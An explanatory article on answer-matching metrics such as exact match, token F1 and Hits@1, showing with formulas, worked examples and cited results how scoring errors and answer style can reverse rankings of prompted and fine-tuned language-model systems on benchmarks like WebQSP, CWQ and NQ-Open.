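# Hits@1, exact match and other answer-matching metrics for language model outputs, and how they change system rankings

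## Reference answers, generated answers and the two kinds of system compared

Answer-matching metrics are rules for automatically marking a computer system's answers to questions. Each rule compares the system's answer with a reference answer, which is the answer or set of answers that the test's makers recorded as correct. Researchers average the marks over all the test questions and publish the result as the system's score, under names such as exact match, F1 and Hits@1. Because human marking is slow and expensive, researchers usually use these scores to decide which of two systems to report as better.

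The metrics date from a time when systems gave short answers. Tan, Min and colleagues (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Replace Traditional KBQA Models?*, point out that traditional systems for knowledge-base question answering (KBQA) returned either a formal query or a precise answer, which a program could check against the reference. A language model tends to write sentences or paragraphs that contain the answer, and it may use a different name for the answer than the reference does. Any rule for scoring such text must set how far an answer can differ from the reference, and that choice raises or lowers a system's score depending on how the system words its answers.

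### How a benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed test on which many research groups run their systems. It consists of questions, a reference answer for each question, and a scoring rule. Suppose the rule gives the system's answer to question *i* a mark *s*ᵢ between 0 and 1, and the test has *N* questions. The benchmark score is then

score = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*,

which papers usually print as a percentage. Some rules give only 0 or 1, so that the score is simply the share of questions the system got right. Others give fractions for partly correct answers. Most benchmarks also have a training part, whose questions and reference answers developers may use while building a system, and a test part that serves only for the final score.

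In open-domain question answering, the questions can be about almost anything, and the system may draw on a large body of text such as Wikipedia. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) studied NQ-Open, a popular benchmark of this kind with 3,610 test questions. The usual rule there counts an answer as correct only if it equals one of the reference answers, ignoring case, punctuation and articles. The list of reference answers can be incomplete, so this rule can reject correct answers. For example, "Jicheng" is a correct answer to a question about what Beijing was previously called, but it is not on the list, so a system that gives it gets no credit.

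Text-to-SQL benchmarks have the same structure with one more step. SQL is the standard language for querying databases, and the system must turn a question in ordinary English into an SQL query. *ROSE* (Pei, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which the benchmark supplies a question, a database and one reference query. The system writes its own query, and a program runs both queries on the database and compares the results. Other rules compare the two queries as written. Two programmers often write different queries that do the same job, so here too a correct output need not look like the reference.

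### Knowledge bases, WebQSP and CWQ

A knowledge base, or knowledge graph, stores facts as entities and the relations between them. An entity is a particular thing, such as a person, a country or a language. *Simple Is Effective* (Li, Miao and Li, 2024) uses the standard notation, in which each fact is a triple (*h*, *r*, *t*) of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Switzerland, official language, German). To answer a question, a system finds the entities that the question mentions and follows relations from them to the answer, sometimes through several steps, called hops.

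Two benchmarks dominate recent work on language models with knowledge bases. Both are built on Freebase, a large public knowledge base whose last version dates from August 2015. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) counted around 30 papers from 2023 to 2025 that tested systems on one or both benchmarks. They also found many faulty reference answers.

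WebQuestionsSP (WebQSP) contains 4,737 fairly simple questions that originally came from Google's search suggestions. In *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering*, Yih, Richardson and colleagues (2016) had five annotators write a query for each question in SPARQL, a language for querying knowledge bases. The reference answers are the entities that the query returns from Freebase. For "who voiced meg on family guy?" the query starts from the character Meg Griffin and keeps the actors whose performance in that series was a voice performance. Writing queries was quicker than listing answers, partly because a simple question can have many correct answers. In a trial on 50 questions, an expert needed 82 seconds per question to collect the answers by hand and 21 seconds to build the query.

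Talmor and Berant (2018) built ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) from WebQSP in *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*. A program made WebQSP queries harder by adding a condition, a comparison, a superlative or a further step, and crowd workers rewrote the machine-generated questions in natural English. CWQ has 34,689 questions, such as "Which of the countries bordering Mexico have an army size of less than 1050?" The reference answers again came from running the queries on Freebase.

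Many of these questions have more than one correct answer. *Enrich-on-Graph* (2025) reports that 48.8% of WebQSP questions and 29.4% of CWQ questions have two or more, and that about 12% of WebQSP questions have ten or more. *Answering Ambiguous Questions via Iterative Prompting* (2023) uses a version of WebQSP recast for Wikipedia text, in which the mean number of answers per question is 22.6 and the median is 1, so a minority of very long lists must account for most of the answers. For roughly half of WebQSP, then, every metric needs a rule for scoring a system that names only some of the correct entities or adds wrong ones, and any single percentage a paper reports depends on that rule.

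The number of test questions, *N*, also varies between papers. Yih and colleagues used 1,639 WebQSP questions for testing. *Expanding End-to-End Question Answering on Differentiable Knowledge Graphs with Intersection* (2021) found that 13 of them had no reference answer and counted all 13 as failures, while *Enrich-on-Graph* lists a test set of 1,628 questions. The effect is small, since 13 questions are 0.8% of the test, but two WebQSP percentages may be averages over slightly different sets of questions.

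### Prompted and fine-tuned systems

Papers on these benchmarks regularly compare fine-tuned systems with prompted ones. In a fine-tuned system, developers have further trained the model that produces the answer on the benchmark's training questions and their reference answers. This training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. In a prompted system, developers leave the parameters unchanged and give the model instructions along with the question, perhaps with a few worked examples.

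The difference matters for scoring because a model trained on thousands of reference answers learns their style as well as facts, including how long they usually are and which of several names for a thing they use. These conventions can be arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a WebQSP question about what the Australian dollar is called, for which the reference answer is "AUD". A model without that training would reasonably write "Australian dollar" and fail an exact comparison.

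Kamalloo and colleagues' results roughly separate the effect of answer format from that of knowledge. They tested OpenAI's InstructGPT on 301 questions from NQ-Open, first with no examples in the prompt and then with 64 question-and-answer pairs from the training data. Its exact match score was 12.6% without the examples and 33.9% with them. Two human annotators, with a third for disagreements, put its accuracy at 71.4% and 75.8%. The examples therefore added 21.3 points under exact match but only 4.4 by human judgment, so most of the apparent improvement probably came from the model writing its answers in the expected form. The sample is small and the annotators were the paper's own authors, but they did not know which model had produced which answer, and the gap is too wide for either limitation to explain.

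The same happens with database queries. Pei and colleagues compared prompted and fine-tuned systems on 500 questions from BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark. They argue that most of the fine-tuned systems learned to imitate the style of BIRD's training queries, while the prompted systems wrote correct queries in more varied styles and lost credit for it when the scoring rule compared their results with the reference. One of the five fine-tuned systems, OmniSQL, had trained mainly on a separate set of synthetic queries, and it lost more credit in this way than the other four. That fits the explanation that the advantage comes from training on BIRD itself and that fine-tuning on other data brings less of it. However, the comparison includes only five fine-tuned systems, and their underlying models also differ in strength.

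A prompted system can pick up some of a benchmark's style from examples, but the same examples can bring two systems much closer to the reference format in one case than in the other. *Battle of the Large Language Models* (2023) tested several models on older text-to-SQL benchmarks whose reference queries attach the word "alias" to table names. When the prompt included one or five examples from those benchmarks, the models began to copy this style. Meta's LLaMA added "alias" to more than 86% of its queries, while only 16% of the queries from Google's Bard showed the change of style.

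Some systems combine the two approaches. SubgraphRAG, built by Li and colleagues, trains a small neural network on the benchmark's questions to pick out relevant triples from the knowledge base. By default, it passes the best 100 to a language model, such as GPT-4o, that has not been trained on the benchmark. The prompt contains a worked example and tells the model to return its answers as a list, each with the prefix "ans:". For marking, SubgraphRAG belongs with the prompted systems because the prompted model writes the answers. The formatting instructions serve some of the same purpose as fine-tuning, since they give a scoring program a clean list to work with.

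Training on a benchmark can help a system in ways other than teaching it the answer format. Li and colleagues found that over half of the WebQSP test questions, or variants of them, appear in the CWQ training set, which is unsurprising given how Talmor and Berant made CWQ. RoG, a fine-tuned system, had been trained on both benchmarks together. When Li and colleagues retrained it on each one separately, the share of WebQSP questions for which its output contained at least one correct answer fell from 86.7% to 82.2%. Part of the drop may come from having less training data, but a fine-tuned system's lead can have sources that changing the metric would not remove.

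Published margins between the two kinds of system are often narrow. *KnowPath* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists fine-tuned and prompted systems separately in one results table, using the same metric for all of them. On CWQ, the best fine-tuned system, ChatKBQA, scores 76.5%, and the best prompted one, the paper's own KnowPath, scores 73.5%. On WebQSP, KnowPath leads with 89.0%, and the fine-tuned RoG scores 85.7%. Judging by the InstructGPT figures, a different treatment of answer format could easily open or close gaps of about three points, although those figures come from another benchmark and an older model.

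*Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) uses a language model as well as a string comparison to mark answers, so that correct answers worded differently from the reference do not lose credit. The paper calls its string comparison exact match, but it only requires the reference string to appear somewhere in the output. This is much easier to satisfy than the NQ-Open rule of the same name, which requires the whole answer to equal the reference.

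### A worked example: the languages of Switzerland

A single question is enough to show how much room a scoring rule has. Take the question "Which languages are official or national in Switzerland?", with the reference set German, French, Italian and Romansh. Romansh is the least familiar of them. *SwissADT* (2024), a paper on translation for Swiss languages, describes it as an official language with nearly 35,000 native speakers, and *Expanding the WMT24++ Benchmark with Rumantsch Grischun, Sursilvan, Sutsilvan, Surmiran, Puter* (2025) counts it among the country's four national languages. Three systems give these outputs:

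- Output A: "German"
- Output B: "English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Romansh"
- Output C: "german, french, italian, romansh"

Output A contains nothing false but leaves out three of the four languages. Output B lists all four but adds three incorrect ones, and a reader who did not already know the answer could not tell which to discard. Output C names exactly the right languages and differs from the reference only in using lowercase letters. Most people would choose C as the best answer. Whether a metric ranks C first depends on which of these differences it counts.

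A metric is strict about a feature of an answer if a difference in that feature lowers the score, and lenient about it otherwise. The features in this example are capital letters, missing languages and surplus languages. Other features include extra words around the answer and alternative names such as "Rumantsch". A metric can be strict about one feature and lenient about another. For example, a rule could ignore capital letters but require every language in the reference set and no others. Another rule could accept any output that contains at least one of the four names exactly as the benchmark stores them, which makes it strict about capital letters but lenient about anything the system left out or wrongly added.

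## When scoring errors reverse the order of two systems

A metric can reject many correct answers and accept many wrong ones, yet still rank the better system higher. Whether the ranking is right depends mostly on how evenly the errors are split between the two systems.

True accuracy, *a*, is the share of questions that a system answered correctly, as careful human markers would judge. Missed credit, *m*, is the share of its correct answers that the metric marks wrong. False credit, *f*, is the share of its wrong answers that the metric marks correct.

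### The score formula

Out of *N* questions, the system answers *aN* correctly, and the metric accepts a share 1 − *m* of those answers. The system gets the other (1 − *a*)*N* questions wrong, and the metric accepts a share *f* of those. Adding the accepted answers and dividing by *N* gives the observed score:

*s* = *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for language models that mark answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls the formula the classical misclassification relationship and traces the corresponding correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests for disease.

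In an example from Lee and colleagues, *m* is 0.1 and *f* is 0.3. A system with a true accuracy of 50% then scores 60%, and one with 90% scores 84%. Scores are too high for systems with a true accuracy below 75% and too low for those above it, but the stronger system still ranks first.

This holds generally. The formula rearranges to *s* = *f* + *a*(1 − *m* − *f*). If systems A and B have the same *m* and the same *f*, subtracting one score from the other gives

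*s*(A) − *s*(B) = (*a*(A) − *a*(B)) × (1 − *m* − *f*)

As long as *m* + *f* is below 1, the last factor is positive, so the system with the higher true accuracy also has the higher score. This condition only requires the metric to accept correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. Equal error rates then shrink the gap between the systems, in this example from 40 points to 24, but cannot reverse it. Apart from chance, a reversal against true accuracy therefore requires error rates that differ between the systems, unless the metric accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones.

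### Two invented examples

The numbers in this table are invented. They show how a prompted system and a fine-tuned one can change places in either direction.

| Metric | System | True accuracy *a* | Missed credit *m* | False credit *f* | Score *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Prompted | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.600 |
| Strict | Fine-tuned | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.665 |
| Lenient | Prompted | 0.66 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.728 |
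| Lenient | Fine-tuned | 0.70 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.715 |

Under the strict metric, the prompted system answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly but loses credit for 200 of those answers because it words them differently from the reference. The fine-tuned system answers 700 correctly and loses credit for 35, so it leads by 6.5 percentage points when it should trail by 10. The prompted system loses credit for 25% of its correct answers here, but anything above about 17% would be enough to reverse the order.

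The prompted system is slightly less accurate than the fine-tuned system, but it scores higher under the lenient metric. It writes long answers that mention many names, and in a fifth of its wrong answers one of those names happens to match the reference. This adds 68 undeserved marks per 1,000 questions, compared with 15 for the fine-tuned system.

Differences in missed credit can be as large in practice as in the strict example. In the NQ-Open test described earlier, InstructGPT answered the same questions with and without examples in the prompt. If exact match gave no false credit, missed credit was about 82% without examples and 55% with them.

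### A measured reversal

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real data. The test used biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, so each system's true accuracy was known from its answer letters. Google's Gemma 3 12B answered 76.6% of the questions correctly and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B answered 71.8%. Mistral Large then judged, without a reference answer, whether each system's reasoning led to the right answer, with the final letter removed. It marked 69.9% of Gemma's responses and 82.6% of Qwen's as correct, turning Gemma's true lead of 4.8 points into a deficit of 12.7.

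The reversal came mostly from Mistral Large rejecting about 25% of Gemma's correct answers but 1% of Qwen's. Its false credit rates were very high, at 65% for Gemma and 61% for Qwen, but they were nearly equal and so contributed little to the reversal.

If *m* and *f* are known, the formula can be solved for true accuracy, giving *a* = (*s* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*). To use this correction, researchers need a human-marked sample of answers from each system. When Fiedler corrected both biology scores with the error rates measured on Qwen alone, Gemma's apparent deficit grew to 33 points. Using separate error rates for each model removed most of the bias, but the estimate was too uncertain to be useful because the original marking was so poor.

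A correct order doesn't prove that a metric is good, either. On MMLU-Pro's law questions, Mistral Large greatly overstated both systems' accuracy, but by almost the same amount, so the measured gap was 2.5 points and the true gap was 2.6. Fiedler attributes this to luck.

Most papers that use an automatic metric give no estimate of *m* or *f*. A meta-analysis in *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) found that researchers rarely check automatic marking of answers against human judgment. Both rates also depend on the combination of metric, system and benchmark. For example, they change with the judge model, and researchers have measured separate error rates for text-to-SQL metrics.

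### When both orders are right

The formula assumes that everyone agrees on what a correct answer is, but people can reasonably disagree when a question has several reference answers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that system X names at least one correct entity on 90 of 100 questions and gives exactly the full list on 50, while system Y manages 80 and 60. X ranks first under any-hit, which gives credit for one correct entity, and Y ranks first under whole-set match, which requires the full list and nothing else. Neither ranking is wrong, because the better system depends on what the user needs. Someone who needs one official language of Switzerland to write a letter in should prefer X, while someone printing a form in all of them should prefer Y.

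Human marking can also reverse the order of two systems. In *CUS-QA*, Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025) collected questions about local knowledge from Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine and had two annotators judge each answer on four criteria: whether it was correct, whether everything in it was true, whether it kept to what the question asked, and whether it was grammatical and in the right language. On the Ukrainian questions asked in English, Mistral 7B gave a correct answer 29.4% of the time and EuroLLM 9B 26.8%. When an answer had to meet all four criteria, Mistral fell to 14.8% and EuroLLM to 21.3%. Most of Mistral's drop came from answers that added information the question hadn't asked for.

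When two metrics rank a pair of systems in opposite orders, researchers can look for the reason by having people mark the answers under each metric's intended definition of correctness. If the human marks reproduce both rankings, the metrics define correctness differently. If the marks contradict one ranking, that metric's scores contain errors, or the gap between the systems is small enough to be due to chance.

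### Sampling noise and paired tests

Chance enters because a benchmark contains only some of the questions that its makers could have asked. A different selection would have given slightly different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool, which gives a standard error, the typical distance between the observed score and the score on the whole pool. For marks of 0 or 1 it is

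SE = √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *N*)

For a score of 80% on 1,600 questions, about the size of the WebQSP test set, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,600) = 0.01, or one percentage point. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 78% to 82%.

If two scores each have a standard error of 1 point and the systems answered different questions, the standard error of the gap is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points, and a gap below 2.8 points could easily be chance. But systems on a benchmark answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, so an unlucky selection of hard questions lowers both scores and changes the gap little. Ignoring this usually overstates the noise. Miller therefore recommends a paired analysis, which uses the difference between the two systems' marks on each question.

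McNemar's test does this for marks of 0 or 1. It uses only the questions on which the systems disagree. Let *b* be the number that only system A got right and *c* the number that only system B got right. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form of the test statistic:

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

A value above 3.84 means that a split at least this uneven would occur less than 5% of the time if the systems were equally good. When there are few disagreements, an exact version of the test is safer. It calculates how often *b* + *c* tosses of a fair coin would give a result at least this uneven. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses it to compare two models on Yiddish.

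Suppose two systems score 80% and 78% on 1,600 questions, a difference of 32 questions. If exactly one system is right on 160 questions, with the leader right on 96 and the other on 64, then χ² is 31² / 160 = 6.0, and the lead is probably real. If exactly one is right on 400 questions, split 216 to 184, then χ² is 2.4, and the lead could well be due to chance. The published scores are the same in both cases, so a reader cannot calculate χ² without the results for each question.

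On small benchmarks, many leads could be due to chance. In *DRBENCHER* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and Gemini Flash 18.4% on 268 questions, and by McNemar's test, a difference at least that large would occur by chance 24% of the time. Chance is an unlikely explanation when the split is lopsided on a larger test. In *IRC-Bench* (2026), adding examples to GPT-4o's prompt corrected 400 wrong answers and made 120 correct answers wrong, for a McNemar χ² of about 150.

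Metrics that give fractional scores, such as answer-set F1, need another method. In a paired bootstrap, a program draws *N* questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap between the two systems' scores on those questions. Fiedler repeats this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the gaps as the confidence interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many independent questions, because a formula for the paired standard error gives the interval directly.

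Both methods understate the noise if they treat related questions as independent. Miller found that adjusting for this dependence tripled the standard error on DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage. CWQ may have a milder form of the problem, because its makers derived several questions from each WebQSP query.

Significance tests don't detect bias in a metric. In the invented strict example, the fine-tuned system's false lead of 6.5 points would be highly significant on 1,600 questions, and adding more questions would make it look more certain. In the invented lenient example, the lead of 1.3 points is about the size of the unpaired noise, so a test might well have found it not significant.

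### Comparing whole rankings

With more than two systems, a reversal is one pair among many. Kendall's tau summarises how well two rankings agree. For every pair of systems, one checks whether both rankings put the same system first. If *C* pairs agree and *D* pairs disagree, and there are no ties, then

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly opposite ones. It depends only on how many pairs of systems are reversed, so a swap at the top of the table lowers it as much as one at the bottom, and the size of the score gap between the two systems makes no difference.

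For example, Libovický and colleagues scored five models on the Czech questions in CUS-QA with chrF, which measures how many short runs of characters an answer shares with the reference, and also had Llama 3.3 70B mark the answers.

| System | Correct by human judgment (%) | chrF | Marked correct by Llama 3.3 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.7 | 42.4 | 57.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 39.2 | 32.6 | 39.1 |
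| EuroLLM 9B | 35.5 | 26.2 | 35.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.7 | 26.5 | 28.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.0 | 20.2 | 22.8 |

Five systems make ten pairs. ChrF reverses the human order of one pair, EuroLLM and Llama 3.1, so τ = (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. The Llama judge matches the human order on all ten.

String metrics ranked the systems well across the text questions in all three countries. Libovický and colleagues measured agreement using Spearman's correlation, which compares the systems' positions in two rankings and also runs from −1 to 1. It averaged 0.87 for chrF, and 0.83 and 0.73 for ROUGE-L and BLEU, which also measure shared text. The same metrics did much worse on single answers, where the correlation between score and human verdict was 0.59 for chrF and 0.48 for ROUGE-L. The two kinds of correlation are not strictly comparable, but the contrast fits the score formula, since errors on individual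 answers barely change a ranking if they affect every system about equally. The Llama judge's errors on the Czech questions were similar across the five models, with missed credit between roughly 5% and 9% and false credit between 3% and 5%.

In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), the automatic judge disagreed with human annotators on 7% to 10% of answers from four frontier models. But it raised all four scores by similar amounts, between 0.9 and 2.0 points, and left their order unchanged.

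CUS-QA suits string metrics. Most of its answers are short and contain names, and the best model leads by almost 20 points on the Czech questions, a gap that even a crude metric can detect. On questions about images, chrF's average rank correlation fell to 0.55. Each ranking also has only five systems, so a single swap changes the correlation noticeably. Most importantly for comparisons with fine-tuned systems, all five were prompted. None had learned the style of CUS-QA's reference answers, so one of the main reasons for error rates to differ was absent.

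## Exact match and the normalisation of case, articles and punctuation

Exact match gives an answer full credit if it equals a reference answer and none otherwise. It depends more than any other common metric on how closely a system copies the style of the reference answers. Most researchers use the version from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, in which crowd workers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages and marked the answers in the text. *SQuAD* (2016) defines exact match alongside a word-overlap score, F1, and both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". The rule has hardly changed since, and *BOS Summary* (2026) applies both metrics to QuAC, a benchmark of questions from conversations.

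### The SQuAD rule step by step

Before comparing two strings, a program normalises both of them. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) prints typical scoring code, which works in four steps:

1. Change every letter to lower case.
2. Delete punctuation marks without leaving a space.
3. Replace the words "a", "an" and "the" with a space.
4. Shrink each run of spaces to one space and trim the ends.

"The Eiffel Tower." becomes "eiffel tower" and so matches "Eiffel Tower". The order of the steps matters. "A.I." loses its full stops in step 2, becomes "ai" and matches "AI". If the program removed articles before punctuation, it would treat the "a" in "a.i." as an article and leave only "i".

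Let *ŷ*ᵢ be the system's answer to question *i*, *G*ᵢ the list of reference answers, and *n*(*x*) the normalised form of a string *x*. The definition in Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026), in *SAGE-QA*, then amounts to

*e*ᵢ = max over *g* in *G*ᵢ of **1**[*n*(*ŷ*ᵢ) = *n*(*g*)]

where **1**[…] is 1 if the two strings are equal and 0 if they differ. The exact match score is the average of *e*ᵢ over all questions. Because of the maximum, an answer needs to equal only one entry on the list. The entries are often aliases, meaning different names or wordings for the same answer, such as "UK" and "United Kingdom". An extra alias can raise a system's score but never lower it, so the same rule is more lenient on a benchmark with longer lists.

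Even people scored only 77.0% under this rule when *SQuAD* estimated human performance. Each question in its development and test sets has at least three answers from crowd workers, and *SQuAD* treats the second as a person's attempt and the others as references. Most mismatches came from optional words, as when one person wrote "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough", and few came from real disagreement about the answer.

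### What normalisation repairs and what it damages

In the Switzerland example, output C reads "german, french, italian, romansh". If the benchmark stores its reference as the single string "German, French, Italian, Romansh", output C fails a raw comparison because it is in lower case, but passes after step 1. Outputs A and B fail either way, so normalised exact match ranks the best answer first. However, "German, French, Italian and Romansh" still fails because of the extra "and", and any list that starts with French fails too.

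The result changes if the benchmark stores the four languages as separate reference answers. Exact match takes the maximum score over the references, so each language counts as a complete answer and output A, "German", gets full credit. Output C, read as one string, equals none of the four and gets no credit. Exact match on strings therefore suits questions with a single answer, and lists of entities need metrics that compare them item by item.

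Normalisation can also turn different answers into the same string, and it fails to match many equivalent answers. The results in this table follow from the four steps.

| System's answer | Reference answer | Normalised forms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. | US | us / us | Rightly accepted |
| us (the pronoun) | US | us / us | Wrongly accepted |
| WHO (the health agency) | The Who (the band) | who / who | Wrongly accepted |
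| 39.7 | 3.97 | 397 / 397 | Wrongly accepted |
| $5 | 5% | 5 / 5 | Wrongly accepted |
| s block | s-block | s block / sblock | Wrongly rejected |
| September 8, 2010 | 8 September 2010 | september 8 2010 / 8 september 2010 | Wrongly rejected |
| 0 | zero | 0 / zero | Wrongly rejected |
| 5 km | 5 kilometres | 5 km / 5 kilometres | Wrongly rejected |

Most wrong acceptances are unlikely in practice, since few systems will answer a question about a rock band with the name of a health agency. Removing the decimal point is a more realistic danger, because an answer that is wrong by a factor of ten can get full credit. Wrong rejections are common. The "s-block" case comes from Kamalloo and colleagues, and *Quasar* (2017) reports that human testers lost credit for typing "0" where the reference was "zero".

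The code deletes only the punctuation marks on an ordinary English keyboard. It turns "1914-1918" with a hyphen into "19141918" but leaves the same range unchanged if it is written with a longer dash, so the two don't match. Curly apostrophes and accents ("Beyoncé" and "Beyonce") can also prevent a match. A benchmark's makers can add only the variants they anticipate to the list of aliases.

Removing articles turns some answers, such as the band name The The, into empty strings. This can cause scoring errors on SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the benchmark with many questions that the passage doesn't answer. A system should abstain on these questions, and their reference answer is an empty string, so a naive rule would count "The The" as a correct abstention. Sekharan and colleagues avoid this problem by recording abstentions before normalising the answers.

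The rule also needs rewriting for other languages. *FQuAD* (2020), a French counterpart of SQuAD, removes ten French forms, including "le", "la", "l'" and "du". Japanese has no articles, and *JaQuAD* (2022) drops the article step.

### Token-level F1

Token-level F1 gives partial credit for shared words. A token here is simply a word after normalisation. If the answer and the reference have *c* tokens in common, counting repeated words as often as they occur in both, then

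precision *P* = *c* / (tokens in the answer)

recall *R* = *c* / (tokens in the reference)

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F1 is 0 if the strings share no token. As with exact match, each question gets its best score over the list of references, and the benchmark score is the average over questions. The name F1 is also used for a score over sets of entities, which counts whole entities instead of words, and Sekharan and colleagues report an F1 based on counts of right and wrong answers over the whole test.

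Suppose the reference is "Sweden" and the system writes "The country is Sweden". The answer contains the reference's only token, so recall is 1. If the scoring program keeps the article, the answer has four tokens, precision is 1/4 and F1 is 2 × 0.25 × 1 / 1.25 = 0.40. If the program removes "the", precision is 1/3 and F1 is 0.50. Both scores are called token F1, and papers don't always state which version they report.

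An answer that contains all *r* words of the reference plus *k* extra words has an F1 score of 2*r* / (2*r* + *k*), so extra words lower the score most when the reference is short. With a one-word reference, nine extra words reduce a fully correct answer's score to 0.18. If the reference is "Sweden", the answer "Not Sweden" scores 0.67, well above "The country is Sweden", because F1 measures only word overlap, not what the words mean together.

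For Japanese, which doesn't separate words with spaces, *JaQuAD* counts characters instead of words. In its example, a reference of 10 characters and an answer of 13 share five, which gives a score of 2 × 5 / 23 = 43.5%. One of the five, 民, appears in the word for "residents" in the reference and in "national self-determination" in the answer, so part of the credit comes from a coincidence of spelling.

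### One model, three prompts

Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, measured how much answer length can affect F1. They used LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long personal conversations spread over many sessions. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini the conversation as input and varied only the instructions on how to answer.

F1 was 18.7% with the prompt from the paper on SimpleMem (a memory system for language models), 36.1% with the prompt from the original LoCoMo paper, and 52.9% with a prompt that asked for terse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute the whole 34-point difference to wordiness. They don't report how many answers were correct under each prompt, so some of the gain could have another cause, but changing the answering instructions is unlikely to have nearly tripled the number of correct answers.

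When the same paper compared ten ways of handling memory on LoCoMo, with a language model as judge, the scores ranged from 45.0% to 66.5%. Changing only the answering prompt moved F1 by more than that 21.5-point range. F1 scores from two LoCoMo papers with different answering prompts are therefore very weak evidence of which memory system is better.

### Exact match against human judges

In 2023, two studies compared string matching with human judgment on open-domain questions. Kamalloo and colleagues tested twelve systems on 301 questions from NQ-Open. Ten were fine-tuned systems that search Wikipedia for relevant passages and pass them to a trained model, which produces the answer. The other two were InstructGPT with no examples and with 64 examples, answering from memory. The twelve systems gave 1,490 different answers. The annotators saw only the question and the answer, were not told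 whether it was a reference answer, and could use a search engine. They disagreed on 13.6% of the answers.

The last column of the table is the missed credit that the two accuracy columns imply, assuming that exact match gave no false credit.

| System | Exact match (%) | Token F1 (%) | Human judgment (%) | Missed credit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9 | 50.5 | 75.8 | 55 |
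| EMDR² | 53.2 | 62.6 | 73.1 | 27 |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 61.2 | 73.1 | 31 |
| R2-D2 | 52.8 | 61.4 | 71.4 | 26 |
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6 | 27.5 | 71.4 | 82 |
| RocketQAv2 + FiD | 49.8 | 58.7 | 70.1 | 29 |
| GAR+ + FiD | 50.8 | 59.7 | 69.4 | 27 |
| EviGen | 51.8 | 59.5 | 67.1 | 23 |
| Contriever + FiD | 46.5 | 55.9 | 66.5 | 30 |
| ANCE+ + FiD | 48.2 | 55.9 | 65.8 | 27 |
| FiD | 47.8 | 55.4 | 64.8 | 26 |
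| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 58.8 | 22 |

Exact match ranks the fine-tuned system higher in all 20 pairings of the two InstructGPT versions with the ten fine-tuned systems. The human judges reversed 17 of these rankings and found one tie. In the other two, EMDR² and FiD-KD stayed ahead of InstructGPT prompted without examples. Token F1 also ranks both InstructGPT versions below all ten fine-tuned systems, so partial credit for shared words doesn't resolve the disagreement with the human judges.

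With 301 questions, each human score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so InstructGPT's 2.7-point lead over the best fine-tuned systems could be chance. But under exact match it trailed EMDR² by 19 points on the same questions, and the random choice of questions can't explain that disagreement with the human scores.

Exact match ranked the ten fine-tuned systems much more as the human judges did. The missed credit for these systems was fairly even, between 22% and 31%, and the judges reversed the order of seven of the 45 pairs. Kendall's tau between exact match and human judgment is about 0.65 for these ten systems and 0.23 for all twelve.

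Kamalloo and colleagues then sorted the 493 answers that the annotators accepted and exact match rejected. About half (50.3%) meant the same as a reference. This group includes answers that add or drop a word or two, such as "citizens" for "ordinary citizens" (11.4% of all failures), full sentences that contain the reference (10.1%) and variants of a name (9.3%). List questions caused 20.6% of the failures, and differences in detail, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960", caused 15.0%. Another 14% involved ambiguous questions or wrong references. For instance, NQ-Open lists "K'iche" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, but the correct answer is "Mestizos".

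A benchmark can cover some of these variants by storing each reference as a regular expression, a pattern that matches many spellings, as the older benchmark CuratedTREC does. When Kamalloo and colleagues ran seven of their systems on CuratedTREC, the patterns gave the same ranking as the human judges, except for the two versions of InstructGPT, but understated accuracy by about ten points on average.

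Full-sentence answers account for far more of the failures when all the systems are prompted. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023), people judged 1,200 answers from four instruction-following models. Exact match accepted only 22% of the 961 correct answers, and their median F1 was 0.33. In 61% of the correct answers with an F1 of 0.3 or less, the only fault was that the model wrote more than the reference answer.

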